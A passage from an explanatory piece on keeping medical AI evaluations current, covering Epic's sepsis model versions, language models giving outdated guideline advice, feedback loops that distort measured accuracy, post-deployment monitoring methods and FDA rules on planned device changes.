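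Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition of little clinical value. That is probably fair, though nobody has measured how much of the gap came from the definition and how much from the hospital. Later tests suggest that the hospital matters a lot. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of the first version. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* puts the average at 0.65 but estimates that 99.7% of the variation between results reflects real differences rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to how the model will perform at another hospital.

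In 2022, Epic released a second version, which each hospital can tune to its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, using Sepsis-3. They kept the old version running in the background, so both versions scored the same patients. For the second row of the table, they set each version's threshold to catch 60% of the sepsis cases.

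| Range across the four health systems | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of patients with an alert who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version is clearly better, but most of its alerts are still false. It is also hard to transfer from one hospital to another. Catching 60% of cases took a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or get too many alerts.

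The 60% is also a little high. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, and left out patients whose sepsis began in that time. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would reduce the program's sensitivity there from 60% to 42%.

By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first.

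### Old and new editions of a guideline

Language models learn from texts that include superseded advice. Bergamaschi and colleagues, who turned BMJ Best Practice into test cases, also compared its US articles from December 2025 with those from September 2026. The editors had revised 283 articles, 140 of them in clinically important ways. The researchers wrote 630 cases in which the right plan depends on the new edition.

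One case concerns a 57-year-old man with slightly raised blood pressure and an 8.4% risk of heart disease or stroke in the next ten years. The old guideline recommended drugs for such patients if their risk was at least 10%, so he needed only to change his habits. The new guideline lowers the threshold to 7.5%, so he should now also start a drug.

On average, seven of Google's Gemini models produced acceptable plans in 70.9% of these cases, and they often gave the old advice. They averaged about 77% on the main test, though its cases also differ in other ways. Web search raised the 70.9% average by 4.6 points, and giving the models the new edition raised it by 15. When Bergamaschi and colleagues gave them the old edition instead, every model did worse than with no guideline. A hospital that connects a chatbot to its own guidelines therefore has to keep them current, or connecting them may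 do harm.

These results cover only one company's smaller models, and nobody checked the automatic grader against physicians on these cases. But the differences between editions are large and in the expected direction.

A test of whether a model is up to date has to focus on the advice that changed. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) found that models followed some recommendations from guidelines published after the models' release. The researchers read 20 such cases and found that some new guidelines had kept old advice, and that other recommendations needed no special knowledge. A model with no recent knowledge can therefore score quite well on a new guideline as a whole.

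A model that has the new text may still not apply it properly. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 revisions, giving them the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the changes but carried only 77.9% of them fully into its advice. In other cases it left out, for example, a condition on who should get the treatment.

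The 20-point gap overstates the danger, because 91.6% of the model's answers were clinically correct. Two clinicians also reviewed 300 answers from a much smaller model, in a sample not meant to be representative. They found that 144 did not fully apply the revision, and judged 61 of those clinically incorrect. Telling the smaller model to prioritise the new evidence reduced the share of answers that kept outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3%, but did not significantly change how often it applied a revision in full.

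Some revisions withdraw advice. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of sacituzumab govitecan, a cancer drug. In 2024 the European urology guideline recommended that doctors consider it. The 2025 edition dropped the recommendation after the drug lost its American approval for urinary tract cancers. A test that still listed the drug as an acceptable answer would now reward a model for recommending it.

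### A company that rewrites its own standard

Outside medicine, the company that makes the system may also set the standard. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026 it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, arguing that more capable models need judgement in situations the instructions don't cover.

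A test built from the retired style rules would still give a score, but the score would no longer show whether a model behaves as OpenAI wants. A new test would probably be harder to mark, because two graders can easily agree on whether a reply follows a formatting rule but may well disagree on whether it shows care. Some of what OpenAI had written down is in effect a matter of judgement again, which may be right for the models but makes their behaviour harder to check.

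### When a correct warning looks like a false alarm

A system in use can change the outcomes that people later use to score it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate without treatment. A program flags 80 of them, along with 90 patients who would have been fine. Doctors treat everyone flagged, and the treatment prevents deterioration in 60 of the 80.

| | Nobody sees the warnings | Doctors act on the warnings |
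|---|---|---|
| Warned, and deteriorated | 80 | 20 |
| Warned, and did not deteriorate | 90 | 150 |
| Not warned, and deteriorated | 20 | 20 |
| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| Share of warnings that seem right | 47% | 12% |

The program has prevented 60 of 100 deteriorations, yet its measured performance has fallen sharply. If the treatment had worked for all 80 patients, the measured sensitivity would have been zero. Retraining the program on these records would be more dangerous, because it could learn to classify patients like those 60 as safe and stop warning about them.

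*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) calls such treatments "confounding medical interventions" and proposes correcting for them with causal inference, which here means estimating what would have happened without the treatment. Such estimates depend on knowing why doctors treated some patients and not others, and records often omit those reasons.

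With sepsis, the opposite error is also possible, and alerts can seem more accurate than they are. Studies usually count a patient as having a suspected infection only if a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both. Suppose that 15 of the 90 false alarms concern patients whose organs are failing for some other reason. If the alerts lead doctors to order both for these patients, all 15 may count as sepsis. Leaving aside any effect of treatment, the share of alerts that seem right would rise from 47% to 56%.

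Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, but they point out that the rate of sepsis did not change significantly when the second version arrived, and that the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first. This makes a new distortion less likely, but the earlier alerts may already have been affecting the records.

The cleanest solution is to run a program silently and compare its warnings with what happens. Wong and colleagues could not do this with both versions because the hospitals depended on the alerts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* suggests trials that randomly assign whole units or hospitals to use the program or not. In the example, units using the program would have 40 deteriorations per 1,000 patients and units not using it would have 100, which would show the benefit. If the program ran silently in the units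 not using it, the researchers could also measure its accuracy there.

### Monitoring when the right answers come late or never

Most hospitals cannot run a new trial each year, and in many cases nobody ever learns what the right answer would have been. Hospitals can still watch for signs of problems.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Track the inputs and outputs, such as patients' ages and the number of alerts | A new mix of cases, or a fault in the data | A change in the right answers to the same inputs |
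| Have experts review a sample of answers | Any error that the experts recognise | Rare errors, and errors that the experts share |
| Compare the answers with a second system's | Cases where the two systems disagree | Errors that both systems make |

Tracking inputs takes little effort, but it would not have detected the change in the blood pressure guideline, because the patients and their readings stayed the same. It also flags harmless changes. If a laboratory switches to a new unit of measurement and the software converts it correctly, the raw data look very different but the answers are as good as before.

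Gren and Dobslaw want experts to spot-check answers regularly and turn each problem into a new test case. A modest sample will catch common errors but miss rare ones. If one answer in 200 is dangerous, a random sample of 100 has a 61% chance of containing none, and a sample needs about 600 answers to have a 95% chance of including at least one. The experts also have to know about the latest guideline.

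A second system can check every answer, but two models that learned from the same old texts will agree on the same outdated advice. Disagreement is also ambiguous, because it can increase when an update improves one model, for example by making it follow the new blood pressure threshold. Disagreements are most useful for choosing which cases an expert should review, as long as the expert also sees some cases where the systems agree.

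None of these methods detects updates well, so testers can keep a fixed set of cases and run it whenever the system changes. Gren and Dobslaw note that providers of language models often update them, sometimes subtly, so a hospital that rents a model should find out whether the provider will give advance notice of updates.

### American rules on planned changes

Manufacturers used to have to apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a significant change to an authorised medical device, a rule poorly suited to software that changes often. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application.

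Under FDA guidance first finalised for AI devices in December 2024, a plan for changing a device should describe the intended changes, set out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a sepsis program might plan to retrain it on data from each hospital's patients and release the new version only if it detects at least as many cases as before with no more false alarms. The changes must stay within the device's intended use.

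Such a plan handles the manufacturer's own changes much better than changes in the world. If the protocol tests each new version against Sepsis-3 and doctors later adopt SOFA-2, every version can pass a test that no longer measures what doctors want. A good plan would therefore include steps to take when the reference standard changes.

Manufacturers of marketed devices must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused or contributed to, as well as malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals have reporting duties too. These rules work better for a broken pump than for a program that has become slightly less accurate, because nobody may notice that the program caused a particular missed diagnosis. The FDA can require further studies of some devices, but it has no general rule requiring manufacturers to keep measuring accuracy. Its draft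 guidance from January 2025 encourages them to plan for such monitoring, and in September 2025 the agency asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use.

*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* goes further and calls for regular audits and recertification, with official limits on drift. This would catch gradual declines that incident reports miss. But it would be expensive for small manufacturers and hospitals, and someone would still have to supply the right answers for each audit.

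### How often to validate again

The more often testers repeat a validation, the sooner they can notice a decline. But panels take a lot of work (MYCIN's ten cases required 800 ratings), and small tests can miss a decline even when they are frequent. With 200 cases and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error is about two percentage points, so a fall of three points could easily go unnoticed. A monthly test with a 5% chance of a false alarm will also raise at least one false alarm in 46% of years in which nothing has changed.

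It therefore seems better to choose the check according to what has changed. Running a fixed set of cases after every update takes little effort. Marking old cases again is worthwhile when a guideline or definition changes, and collecting data from new patients makes sense at longer intervals or when monitoring suggests a problem. The interval should be shorter where errors do more harm. The fixed set also needs replacing from time to time, because developers who see the results will gradually fit the system to it.

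Each new test also makes it harder to compare results over time. Suppose that a program scored 90% last year, and that its new version scores 86% this year on cases marked by a new guideline. It looks as if the update made the program worse. Running both versions against both standards could show otherwise:

| | Old guideline | New guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 90% | 78% |
| New version | 88% | 86% |

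The new guideline is harder for both versions, but under it the update does eight points better than the old version. Wong and colleagues could make this kind of comparison because they had kept Epic's old version running. The 2021 AUC of 0.63 would have been a poor baseline because it came from different patients and a different definition of sepsis.

Testers can fill in such a table only if they have kept the old version, the old cases and enough detail in each record to apply the new definition. Medical research often lacks that detail. The German *S3 guideline on sepsis* (2025) adopts Sepsis-3 but states that much of the evidence behind its recommendations comes from patients selected under older definitions.
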